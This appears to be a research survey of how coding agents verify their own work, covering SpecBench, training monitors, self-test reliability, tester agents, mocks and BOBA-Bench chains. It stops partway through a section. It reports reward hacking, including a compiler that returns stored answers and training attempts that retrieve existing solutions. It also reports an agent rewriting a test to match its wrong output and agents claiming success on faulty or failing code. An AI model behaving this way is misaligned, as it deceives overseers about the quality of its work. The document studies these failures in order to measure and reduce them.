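The *evaluation gap* is the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden tests. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured it on 30 programming tasks, from a small parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. (They call it the "reward hacking gap". Krentsel and colleagues use "evaluation gap" for something else, a check's failure to enforce the written requirements under the conditions it assumes.)

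Agents could run the visible tests as often as they liked. These tests mostly cover one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine the same features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test groups the rows of a joined table. Each task has a reference solution that passes both suites.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whichever model they used, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden test scores also grew with program size, measured by the length of the reference solution. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in length. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000.

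Program size predicts the gap only roughly, accounting for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The larger programs also had fewer tests relative to their size. Short tasks average 53 visible tests for about 5,100 lines of code, and long tasks average 54 for about 45,600, so tests per thousand lines fall from about ten to about one. This may explain some of the growth in the gap.

Four programs show how different the causes of a gap can be:

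| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Evaluation gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler that returns stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Genuine C compiler from the same search | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| SQL database with isolated features | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

The first two programs came from a single run. The agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, but the search selected a program that recognised the visible test inputs and returned stored answers, because that program scored higher on those tests.

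Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, agents built features that worked separately but not together, as in the SQL database. A positive gap is therefore not proof of gaming, although Zhao and colleagues define it that way. Combining features is harder than building them one at a time, and an honest programmer who ran out of time would leave a gap too. Some of the C compilers had no gap because they didn't work at all, so a gap of zero isn't proof of success either.

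Claude's C Compiler is a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, outside SpecBench. It passes a standard suite of more than 900 C programs. Nearly all of its gap comes from accepting invalid programs, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. The suite checks only that valid programs run correctly, so it could not reveal this fault.

Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, had agents optimise kernels for graphics chips. The visible score measured the speed of the kernel alone, and the hidden score measured the speed of training a whole AI model with it. The share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points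 after 100.

Giving agents more visible tests had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap on the SQL database task fell from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler task, broader visible tests widened the gap by 25 points.

### Training against a check

Reinforcement learning also searches for outputs that pass a check. A model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. A false pass in training can therefore lead the model to produce more bad programs on later tasks, whereas in an ordinary search it produces only one.

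In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team argues that every automatic grader is a stand-in for what people intend. Tests take few resources to run and are fairly hard to fool, but they check only a small part of that intent. An AI judge that grades against a rubric (a list of criteria) can cover more, but a stronger model can learn to exploit it. A reward model, which learns to predict people's judgments, reduces their varied wishes to a fixed approximation. Human experts can judge intent well, but they can't review enough work for training.

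The team trained a Qwen model to repair software, using tests as the reward. In one analysis, 4.3% of attempts retrieved an existing solution, and 72% of these passed, compared with 60% of all attempts. Rewarding every pass would therefore encourage the model to look for existing solutions. The team added a monitor that examined the commands, files and network connections in each attempt and penalised suspicious ones. It then compared models trained with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench:

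| Average share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, with a detected shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed, with no detected shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The monitored model passed the tests less often in total than the unmonitored one. Someone who looked only at the test results would have preferred the unmonitored model, which used shortcuts for two-fifths of its passes. During training without the monitor, the pass rate could stay high while the share of clean passes fell sharply.

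These figures depend on what the monitor can detect, because a shortcut it misses counts as a clean pass. The team kept adding patterns to the monitor during training as the model found new shortcuts. They concluded that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves.

Scoring with rubrics had a similar problem. When AI judges scored web pages from source code and screenshots, the model learned to write longer and longer code to raise its score. When the judge instead used a record of what happened after clicking and typing in a live browser, the results were better and the code didn't keep getting longer.

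The team decided against training a reward model on users' feedback, arguing that a stronger model would learn to exploit it. Instead, it trained directly on conversations between software engineers and a coding assistant, and the resulting model scored 13.3 points higher on one internal benchmark than with ordinary fine-tuning. The method still relied on a proxy, because another language model judged whether each reply expressed approval or dissatisfaction.

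For whole projects written from scratch, the team used an agent as the evaluator. Early versions of the evaluator often approved plausible code without running it. With improved instructions and the strongest model tested, Claude Opus 4.7, it picked the best of up to four candidate programs about 70% of the time, as measured by the original projects' test suites.

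## Agents that test their own work

On an ordinary task, no hidden tests check an agent's work. The agent stops when it judges the work finished, usually after running checks it chose itself, and the person who set the task may see little more than a message that everything passed. How reliable that message is depends on how many of its own errors the agent can catch.

### Grading the first complete solution

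A final score can't measure how well an agent checks its own work. A run may succeed because the first attempt was right or because the agent found and fixed a mistake, and it may fail because the agent missed a mistake or couldn't fix one it had found. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) separated these cases for ten agents on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks carried out by typing commands into a terminal. Each agent used a different language model with the same simple software around it, and attempted every task three times.

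Three language models, one of them also among the ten being tested, read the record of each run and identified the first complete solution, the earliest point at which the agent could have submitted its work. They also classified the checks the agent ran next, up to its first repair, by whether the checks exposed an error, exposed none, or gave no usable result. The models did not see the official grade. Luo and colleagues then replayed the agent's commands in a fresh copy of the environment, stopped at the first complete solution, and ran the official grader on it. This gave two verdicts on the same work, one from the agent's checks and one from the grader.

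An agent running on GLM-5.2 had to complete a proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n* in Coq, a language with its own proof checker. Its first complete proof applied an equation in the wrong direction, and the official grader rejects that version. The agent ran the proof checker, which reported the faulty line. It rewrote the step, ran the checker again, and finished with a correct proof. The agent already had a strong check for this task, but for many tasks it has to invent one.

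The agents ran checks on 99.53% of their first complete solutions, although their standing instructions did not tell them to. When the checks reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time. But the checks caught only 61.43% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only 49.36% of the errors the checks caught.

The formula for pass reliability shows what this does to the meaning of a pass. On average, 31.9% of first solutions were correct (*p*), 90.3% of the correct ones passed the agent's checks (*s*), and the detection rate *d* was 61.4%:

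0.319 × 0.903 / (0.319 × 0.903 + 0.681 × 0.386) ≈ 0.52

Luo and colleagues measured 51.52%. The formula is only approximate here because each input is an average over ten models. In round numbers, 100 first solutions divide like this:

| First solution | Checks exposed an error | Checks exposed no error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 42 | 26 |
| Correct | 3 | 29 |

Of the 55 solutions that passed, 26 were wrong. An error missed this way can also carry over into later tasks that build on the same work.

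The differences between models show that the share of passing solutions that are correct depends heavily on *p*. GPT-5.5's checks caught only 49.6% of its wrong first solutions, while those of Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, caught 69.8%. Yet 64.2% of the solutions that passed GPT-5.5's checks were correct, against 29.8% for the smaller model, because GPT-5.5's first solutions were right about four times as often. The four models with the best final scores had the four lowest detection rates. The errors a strong model still makes may be harder to detect, but the study did not test this.

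The figure of 51.52% describes first solutions after one round of checks. Agents often changed their solutions later, and by the end of the runs 57.34% were correct. The definition of a pass was also generous, and included checks that only confirmed that a required file existed. Output that plainly contradicted the task counted as an exposed error even if the agent overlooked it, so agents may have noticed fewer errors than the detection rate suggests. The labels also contain some mistakes. On 20 runs that people had reviewed, the three labelling models were right 77% to 87% of the time.

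Luo and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.98 between agents' rates of successful repair and their final scores. Part of this correlation is automatic because every successful repair adds to the final score.

### Writing more tests

Asking agents for more tests may not help much if nearly all of them already check their work. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied this on SWE-bench Verified in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.4% of the tasks and wrote new test files for 83.6%, while GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% and wrote new test files for only 2.4%.

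When Chen and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to write at least one test file, it did so on nearly every task and solved 359 of the 500, the same number as before. It solved 27 tasks it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. Two models that normally wrote many tests, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, solved 13 and 9 fewer tasks when told not to write them. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the data don't rule out a real loss of several percentage points. All these agents could still run a project's existing tests or try out a line of code directly, so the experiment compares only different ways of checking.

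The content of the test files may explain part of the result. Statements that print a value outnumbered assertions for each of the five models with enough files to compare. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 such prints and 5 assertions per task. An assertion fails when the value is wrong, but a print only displays the value, so the agent must judge whether it is right. An agent that has misunderstood the task may accept a wrong value.

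### Training agents on their own drafts

Luo and colleagues tried to improve checking and repair through training. A common way to improve a small model (the student) is to train it to imitate a stronger model's (the teacher's) complete runs on many tasks. Those runs show the teacher checking the teacher's drafts, but in use the student has to check its own drafts, which contain different mistakes.

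In their alternative, *student-conditioned verification distillation*, the student works until it has a complete solution. The teacher then takes over in the same environment, with the same history, and with an instruction to check the solution, repair any defect and check again. Luo and colleagues kept only the runs that the official grader accepted, deleted the extra instruction, and trained the student to imitate only the teacher's part. They used the same tasks and number of examples for both methods, with GLM-5.2 as the teacher. The scores are the average percentage of tasks solved on TerminalBench 2.1:

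| Student model | Before training | Imitating whole runs | Imitating the teacher's checks and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6 | 27.7 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2 | 45.3 | 49.8 |

SWE-bench Verified was not part of the training. Imitating whole runs lowered all three models' scores on it, the smallest model's by 25.9 points. With the new method, the smallest model's score fell by 2.2 points and the other two rose by 2.2 and 4.3.

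Better checking doesn't account for all of the improvement. The average gain on TerminalBench was 12.7 points. Better first solutions contributed 5.5 of those points, although the training covered only the work that follows a first solution. Later work on those solutions contributed the other 7.2. Another experiment weakly supports starting from the student's own drafts. Qwen3.5-9B scored 33.3% after training on continuations of its own drafts and 29.2% after training on continuations of the teacher's, but scores after training on drafts by two other students varied by four or five points between runs.

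### Why the tests miss the errors

Detection rates measure how many errors an agent misses but don't explain why. A study of engineering software looks at this more closely. Engineers use finite element analysis to calculate how a plate, a bridge or a machine part deforms under load. A program divides the object into a mesh of small pieces called elements, describes the movement inside each element with simple functions, and combines them all into one large system of equations. A program with a mistake in it often still runs, and it may produce a deformed shape that looks reasonable but is wrong.

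Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, set 17 programming tasks of this kind. A grader compared each submitted program's output with a reference program's on inputs the agent hadn't seen. Six models each attempted every task five times as agents in each of two settings, OpenHands and SimpleAgent. OpenHands is a general framework for coding agents. SimpleAgent is a minimal system that let the model run Python code and told it to test its work. It accepted a submission only if the last program the agent ran had ended without an error. Of the 501 submissions that met this condition, 355 were correct, a pass reliability of 71%.

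The two settings together produced 249 wrong submissions, and in every case the agent had run some kind of check. Hamdi and colleagues read more than 20 of the runs and defined six ways in which the checks had fallen short. They then had language models apply these categories to all 249 submissions, allowing more than one category per submission.

In 182 of the wrong submissions (73.1%), the tests left out conditions that mattered. One task was to calculate how a solid body moves over time under a load. GPT-5.6 Sol tested its program only on a unit cube aligned with the axes. Many quantities equal one or zero on such a cube, so a program can leave out a factor or mix up two directions and still give the right answer. The tests passed, but the program gave wrong results on a mesh of distorted elements.

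In 175 cases (70.3%), the agent relied on checking general properties that a correct program should have but that a wrong one may also have. On the same task, GLM-5.2 confirmed that its stiffness matrix, the table of numbers that relates forces to displacements, was symmetric. It also confirmed a volume factor for the unit cube and that the body responded properly when it moved as a whole without deforming. The agent took these results as proof that its formulas were right, but its program also failed on the distorted mesh. More than half of the wrong submissions (137) combined such general checks with inadequate coverage.

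In 71 cases (28.5%), the tests contained the same error as the program. In one task, about a metal that hardens as it stretches, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter and used that interpretation both in its program and to calculate the expected results for its tests. The tests passed, but the program failed four of the grader's five checks. Additional tests based on the same interpretation would also have passed.

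Agents also changed tests to fit their programs in 30 cases (12.0%). In a related task on hardening, Kimi K3 wrote a test that expected the correct stress value, and the test failed. Instead of repairing the program, the agent replaced the expected value with a calculation that reproduced the program's wrong output. The revised test passed, but the program failed three of five checks.

In 15 cases (6.0%), the agent changed its program after the tests had passed and submitted the new version without testing it. In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna changed how its program updated plastic strain, the permanent part of a deformation. The grader then found a negative value for the accumulated total, which by definition can only grow. All but one of the 15 cases came from SimpleAgent, which checked whether the last run had ended normally but not whether that run had used the submitted code.

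The least common problem, with 11 cases (4.4%), was an assertion too loose to fail. Numerical results are never exact, so a test has to allow some difference from the expected value. GPT-5.6 Luna allowed a difference larger than the expected displacement, so a program that reported no movement would have passed. Luna's actual program failed all six of the grader's checks.

These percentages cover only failed submissions. Hamdi and colleagues did not classify the checks behind the correct ones, and an agent that happens to write a correct program may test it just as poorly. The figures therefore show what let wrong programs through, but not how many failures better tests would have prevented.

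### Separating the coder from the tester

A model that writes good programs doesn't necessarily write good tests. Hamdi and colleagues measured both skills in 15 models, which had to answer in one response without running code. A test succeeded only if it accepted the reference program and rejected every faulty program prepared for it.

| Model | Correct programs | Successful tests |
|---|---|---|
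| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |

Claude Fable 5.1 was the best programmer of the 15, but about half of its tests failed this standard. An agent can program a task correctly but write poor tests for it, or the reverse. In one version of a task on the bending of thin plates, Fable wrote a correct program in all five attempts but no successful tests. For the functions that describe movement inside a plate element, all of its tests succeeded, but only two of its five programs were correct. The two percentages are not on the same scale. A high test score also doesn't guarantee that an agent can verify its own work, because finding prepared faults isn't the same as finding its own.

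Hamdi and colleagues then gave the two jobs to different agents. The coder writes the program. The tester receives the task description and a compiled version of the program, which it can run but not read, and never sees the coder's conversation. This makes the tester an independent verifier. It writes tests, keeps them from one version to the next, and sends the coder the names of the failed tests with comments. Only the tester can submit the program, so the coder can't add a change after the tests have passed.

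For example, in a task on hyperelasticity, the behaviour of very stretchy materials such as rubber, Fable wrote the code and Astra tested it. Fable had already compared its first version with a known exact solution for a uniform deformation, and the displacements agreed to about 10⁻¹¹ in the problem's units. Astra tried other loads and meshes, and 7 of its 15 tests failed. In response to Astra's comments, Fable corrected the tangent, which describes how the internal forces respond to a small further movement, and the number of failures fell to four.

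Astra then moved the whole boundary of the object by the same distance. Every point inside should have moved by that distance too, but one did not. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative in one of the functions that describe movement inside an element. Fable's third version passed all 27 of Astra's accumulated tests, and the official grader accepted it. The test that found the last error checked a general property of the kind GLM-5.2 had relied on. Such checks can reveal errors, but GLM-5.2 wrongly treated passing them as sufficient.

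When Astra wrote the code and Fable tested it, 79 of 85 submissions were correct (93%), compared with 75 (88%) when they swapped roles. The gain in consistency was larger. The estimated chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed was 88.8% with Astra coding and Fable testing, compared with 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable when each answered alone in a single response.

It isn't clear how much of this improvement is due to the separate tester. The study didn't test Astra or Fable working alone as an agent, so the comparison is with models that could not run any code. Some of the improvement may come from running and revising programs, which often helped the six models that worked alone. Fable's gain in single attempts was also very small, from 74 to 75 correct programs out of 85. A fair test, which Hamdi and colleagues suggest for future work, would give one agent the same budget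 as the pair.

The tester's approval was also much less reliable on the hardest tasks. All six wrong submissions from the better pair came from two tasks, and on the functions for the plate element, the tester approved five programs but only one was correct. Both agents read the same description, so separating them doesn't protect against a misunderstanding they share.

### Tests that only confirm

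Agents also write checks that judge other agents' work, for example to decide which solutions another model should learn from in training. Such a check has to accept every valid solution, including ones its author would never have written. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write programs that return pass or fail for any solution to a given task, then ran these programs on 4,993 hidden solutions to 222 tasks, some valid and some not.

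The programs' main weakness was rejecting valid solutions. Depending on the model, they rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. Most of the wrong rejections came from programs that rejected everything, which catches every error but doesn't help the user tell valid solutions from invalid ones.

A pass from the best of these models, GPT-6 Astra, is still strong evidence that a solution is valid. Its programs accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and 5.4% of invalid ones. If half of the submitted solutions were valid, about 93% of those accepted would be valid. However, the programs rejected about a third of the valid solutions.

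The agents could test their checks before submitting them, and Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty checks to find out why this had not helped. In eight cases, the agent had tried only solutions that fitted its own mistaken assumption, which they call *confirmatory self-testing*. For example, one check for a repair to Django wrongly ruled out changes to certain files. The agent tested it with a valid repair to a different file, `query.py`, and with invalid repairs, and kept working until each got the expected verdict. It never tried a valid repair to one of the files the check ruled out. More repairs to `query.py` or more invalid repairs would not have exposed the fault, because a check can reject a bad repair for the wrong reason and still give the right verdict.

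In the other eight cases, the agent never saw its check accept a complete valid solution. One of these checks judged how another agent had handled a bank customer's credit card requests. Its list of permitted operations left out a harmless one, looking up the customer's past disputes. The agent that wrote the check used up its test runs before it could confirm that a valid solution passed, and acknowledged this in its final message. It submitted the check anyway, and the check rejected all nine valid solutions. Yin and colleagues selected these 16 cases to explain known failures, so the even split doesn't show how common either problem is.

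Confirmatory self-testing resembles the cases in which a finite element program and its tests shared an error. In both, the agent draws its examples from the same understanding that produced the work. Yin and colleagues propose, but did not test, tracing every condition in a check back to the task description and then varying whatever the description leaves open. For the Django check, that would mean trying a valid repair in another file.

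### Tests full of stand-ins

An agent can also weaken a test by replacing too much of the program with mocks, like the one in Django's flush test. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, and some real parts, such as a payment service, are too slow or expensive to use in every test. But whoever writes the test decides how a mock behaves. If the real payment service reports a refused card in one format and the mock uses another, the program can pass every test and still fail the first time a real card is refused.

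Agents add mocks more often than other contributors do. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits (recorded changes to a project's files) from 2025 in 2,168 repositories. Of the commits that changed tests, 36% of agents' commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other contributors' commits. Some of this gap could come from the kinds of projects that use agents, so Hora and Robbes also compared contributors within the same repository. Where agents were very active, the typical shares were 36% for agents and 28% for others, a small but significant difference. Where agents were less active, the difference was negligible.

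The study counts mocks without judging whether each was needed, so it can't show that agents use too many. *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they do. It searched tests for common signs of poor design and found no practically meaningful difference between changes made with agents and those made by people alone. Neither study measured how many faults the tests would catch.

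Some developers try to limit mocks through the instruction files that agents read before they start. The file for one project, browser-use, says "Never mock anything in tests, always use real objects!!" with an exception only for the language model. Hora and Robbes found five agent commits in that project that added mocks. Three fell under the exception, but the other two apparently did not.

Banning all mocks would also rule out some useful tests. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that asks a bank to authorise a payment and retries up to three times if the request times out. In the test, a mock bank times out once and then approves. A faulty version of the function sends a third request after the approval. The correct and faulty versions both report a successful payment, so checking the result doesn't reveal the fault. An assertion that the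 mock bank received exactly two requests fails only on the faulty version.

Ning and colleagues studied how well AI writes tests that use mocks. They removed the mocks and the assertions about them from tests for 165 Java and Python tasks, then had language models and agents fill them in. Agents, which can run a test and correct it, produced working Java tests far more often than models that answered in one go. But the agents' mocks did not consistently behave more like those in the reference tests, and their assertions were no better at catching faulty calls. Giving agents more time got somewhat more of their tests to run but did not make the mocks more faithful.

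## Unnoticed mistakes in a chain of twenty requests

In ordinary work, someone asks an agent for a feature, the agent reports that it is done, and the next request usually builds on that code. If the agent's tests missed a mistake, later work depends on faulty code. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured the damage by giving ten models long series of requests and never telling them whether they had succeeded.

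### Building and grading a chain

The benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 requests, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. A program goes through each project's commits from oldest to newest and groups consecutive commits until the group changes both tests and other code. It keeps the group as a request only if the new tests fail before the developers' change and pass after it, and it makes each chain from 20 such requests in a row.

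A language model wrote a description of each request, typically about 500 words long, from the new tests, the commit messages and any linked discussions. It did not see the developers' code. Three models from different companies then compared the description with the tests. Cuadron and Gupta kept a description only if all three agreed that it told a competent engineer everything the tests required.

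The agent receives one description and the project's code, and submits its work when it believes it has finished. The next request starts a new conversation. The agent works on whatever code the earlier conversations left, but it doesn't remember them or know that it is working on a chain.

After each submission, a separate grader runs the hidden tests for that request and for all earlier ones, except tests that the developers' own later changes made obsolete. A failure on the request's own tests is a *silent miss*, and a failure on a test that passed before the submission is a *regression*. The chain continues to the next request whatever the result.

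One chain comes from cleo, a library for building command-line programs. Request 8 was to add three decorators, which are labels above a Python function that register it as a command or describe the command's inputs. `@app.argument` and `@app.option` describe inputs, but each also had to register a command when used alone. GPT-5.6 did this correctly.

Request 9 was to let all three decorators work together on one function. In its new conversation, the agent looked for earlier behaviour to preserve, saw that the latest commit (its own work on request 8) had only just added the decorators, and decided there was none. The agent then changed the decorators so that only `@app.command` registers anything, tested them in combination, saw all 41 application tests pass, and submitted. The new hidden test passed, but two tests from request 8 failed from then until the end of the chain.

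The description of request 9 made this mistake easy, because it didn't mention a decorator used alone. Only 12 of 24 attempts passed. The agent also couldn't run the two tests that failed, because the benchmark never adds its hidden tests to the project. Many teams commit tests with each feature, and their agents would have seen the failure. Across the whole study, 1,111 of the 1,251 regressions that broke an existing test broke one from an earlier request in the same chain, which the agent also couldn't run. In a separate experiment, Cuadron and Gupta left the earlier tests in the project, and success on the next request rose by four to five percentage points for the two models with reliable data.

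### Whether a failure is the agent's fault

Correctness here means passing a fixed set of tests, so flawed tests or request descriptions may have caused some failures. A model that re-examined doubtful cases attributed 795 of the 4,787 failed requests (17%) to faulty tests. No person has yet reviewed a sample of the descriptions. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, their first failures came at the same request 45% of the time, compared with about 5% expected by chance. This could be because certain requests are hard or because their descriptions lack necessary information.

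Another model or another attempt passed 4,614 of the 4,787 failed requests when it started from correct code, so nearly all of them were possible. The tests must have missed some mistakes, as tests on other benchmarks do, and they don't measure readability or user satisfaction.

The projects are all in Python and mostly small. Half had no more than about 420 lines of code when their first chain began. Not every request depends on the one before it. A typical chain's longest sequence of dependent requests, where each uses something that an earlier one introduced, has about six links.

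### Three completion rates

The models completed about 95% of single requests on code that had passed all its tests. Within chains, they completed 66% to 84% of requests. They completed only 51% of the chains. A chain is complete if the final code passes every hidden test that still applies. The table gives results for seven of the ten models, all released between May and September 2026. A chain is *clean* if every request passed when the agent submitted it and no working test broke.

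| Model | Single requests on developers' code | Requests within chains | Chains complete at the end | Clean chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 84.0% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.8% | 80.8% | 61.6% | 50.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.2% | 75.2% | 53.2% | 38.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.1% | 73.2% | 51.5% | 38.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93.4% | 73.0% | 51.2% | 39.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 95.1% | 68.8% | 44.2% | 33.7% |
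| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.6% | 66.2% | 39.2% | 27.5% |

The rate for requests within chains is low partly because the grader counts the same mistake repeatedly. A request counts as complete only if its own tests pass and no test from an earlier request is still failing. An agent that fails request 5, never repairs it, and does everything else correctly gets credit for only 4 of its 20 requests. Across all ten models, 8.6% of requests had a new failure, and another 18.3% had no new failure but still had an unrepaired one from an earlier request.

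The share of clean chains, those with no unnoticed failure, is low mostly because a small risk at each request adds up over 20 requests. If an agent has a 5% chance of an unnoticed failure at each request, it has a 0.95^20, or about 36%, chance of completing a clean chain. The models averaged just under 40%. For each model, a constant failure rate predicts the share of clean chains to within three percentage points, although some models failed more often towards the end. A chain stops being clean at its first failure, so this share can't show whether one mistake leads to others.

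Agents sometimes repaired a failure later, so more chains were complete at the end than were clean throughout. But of the 12,401 tests that failed at some point in the models' first attempts, only 27% ever passed again, usually within one or two requests. Agents seldom seem to look for old mistakes. *FeatureArc* (2026), another benchmark in which agents build on their own earlier work, found that agents did not notice earlier errors in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure.

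### Who wrote the code and whether it was right

When an agent builds on its own earlier work instead of developers' code, the code it starts from was written by an AI and may be wrong. To separate these two effects, Cuadron and Gupta first compared code that had passed every hidden test. Each agent redid its earlier requests until all of them passed, then attempted the next one on both its own code and the developers' code. Across eleven models, success on agents' code ranged from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher than on developers' code, averaging about one point lower. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026), which used chains of three changes, reached the same conclusion, that agents' code was as good a starting point as the developers' as long as the earlier tests still passed.

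Agents failed the next request much more often when they started from code with an unnoticed mistake than from code that had passed verification. In this experiment, Cuadron and Gupta let agents continue after such a silent miss and counted only failures of the next request's own tests, so that the old failure didn't count twice. The first two columns below show how often the next request failed after a verified pass and after a silent miss.

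Requests that follow a miss also tend to be harder, which makes the effect look larger than it is. As a further control, the same models therefore attempted those requests on the developers' code.

| Model | Failed after a verified pass | Failed after a silent miss | Same requests on developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
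| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

For Fable, about half of the 18-point increase came from harder requests, and the remaining 8.7 points could be due to chance. The effect of the broken code is clearer for Astra (15 points) and Kimi K3 (19 points). *ChainSWE* (2026), a benchmark of successive bug repairs, attributes 48% of failures on second and third bugs to the chain rather than to the bug itself.

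Failures also became more frequent as mistakes accumulated. In the continued chains, Astra failed 8% of requests when no earlier mistake remained in the code, 16% with one, 30% with two and 40% with three. These figures don't isolate the effect of each mistake, because requests made when several mistakes remained come late in chains that were already going badly.

### What the agents' own tests added

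The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Of the submissions they made after seeing a passing run, 8.3% failed the request's hidden tests, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. A passing run therefore lowered the chance of failure very little, and 59% of the failed submissions followed one.

Cuadron and Gupta also looked at 300 silent misses and 300 correct submissions from earlier runs by five models. In 184 of the misses (61%), the last test run had passed and the agent had then claimed success, but this was also true of about half of the correct submissions. The last test run had passed in 78% of misses and 73% of correct submissions, so a pass was essentially no evidence that the work was correct, although earlier test runs had probably helped the agents find and fix other errors.

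Better tests alone would not have prevented every miss. In 93 of the 184 cases, the last run used the project's own test suite, not just a test the agent had written for the occasion. In at least 43 of the 300 misses, the agent submitted its work even though it had last seen a test failing, and that same test later failed in grading.

Most submissions in BOBA-Bench are correct, so about 92% of those that follow a passing run are correct. In *FeatureArc*, only 52.7% of stages that ended with a passing self-test also passed the hidden tests for new behaviour. After a failed stage, the figure fell to 24.5%.

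### Asking another model to review the code

A second model can also review the work to catch a mistake before the next request. Cuadron and Gupta collected 109 wrong implementations by each of ten models and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without knowing which model wrote each one. The reviewing models could write and run tests before accepting or rejecting the code.

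The reviewers were right 53% of the time. The seven lenient reviewers, including all four Claude models, accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations. The three strict reviewers, all from OpenAI, rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. GPT-6 Astra accepted about 40% of wrong implementations and 42% of correct ones, so its acceptance was almost no evidence that the code was correct.

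Claude Opus 5.5, the best reviewer, rejected about 23% of wrong code and 8% of correct code. Half the code in the experiment was wrong, so roughly three-quarters of its rejections were justified. In a chain, only about one submission in twelve introduces a new failure. At the same rejection rates, about one in five of its rejections would be justified, and it would still miss most of the mistakes.

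The OpenAI models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models', even though nobody had told them which code was theirs. A model that misreads a request when writing code may accept the same misreading when reviewing the code.

This was a hard test for a reviewer. An agent had already submitted the wrong implementations as finished, usually after testing them, so most of the obvious errors were gone. A reviewer might do better on rougher drafts, but mistakes that survive the agent's own tests are the kind it then builds on in the next request.

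### Telling the agent that it failed

A person who tries out a new feature can often see that something is wrong without knowing why. To test how much that information helps, Cuadron and Gupta sent agents a short message when their work failed hidden tests. The message said that external verification had failed and asked for a repair, but didn't say what was wrong. Because it was based on hidden tests, the signal was more reliable than a real user's would be.

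Five models repaired 29% to 45% of their mistakes in one round when the message arrived in the conversation where the agent had done the work. After a successful repair, the next request was much less likely to fail. For Claude Fable 5, the next request failed 5.7% of the time after a successful repair and 22.7% of the time after a failed one. Some of this difference may exist because the mistakes that agents could repair were easier. Restarting on the same faulty code in a new conversation without the message did not help. Cuadron and Gupta advise users to try out each feature before asking for anything that builds on it.

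In BOBA-Bench's usual setting, each repair starts in a new conversation, so the agent first has to work out what the code does. One repair round after each failure, except at the last request, raised the average share of complete chains from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3's gain is probably inflated, because the single unaided attempt used for comparison was about five points below the model's average over eight attempts. The repairs also raised the share of chains with a regression at some point by three to nine points, depending on the model.

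Naming the failing tests helped considerably more, even though the agent saw only their names and not their code:

| Model and setting | Misses repaired after one bare message | After one message naming the tests | After repeated bare messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, same conversation | 30% | 46% | 54% (up to 8 rounds) |
| Kimi K3, same conversation | 30% | 47% | 59% (up to 8 rounds) |
| Claude Opus 5.5, new conversation | 17% | 45% | 29% (up to 4 rounds) |
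| GPT-6.1 Sol, new conversation | 13% | 37% | 14% (up to 4 rounds) |

In the same conversation, naming the failed tests once worked about as well as telling the agent three times only that its work was wrong. In new conversations, one message with the names worked better than even four rounds without them. But agents that knew which tests had failed made larger changes and more often broke something else. For Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, about 12% of repair rounds with the names broke a working test, compared with 5% to 7% of rounds without them.

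A real user will also sometimes reject correct work. Cuadron and Gupta simulated this on 100 chains by sending the message at random after correct submissions, in addition to every real failure. The table shows the share of chains completed when each agent kept one conversation throughout:

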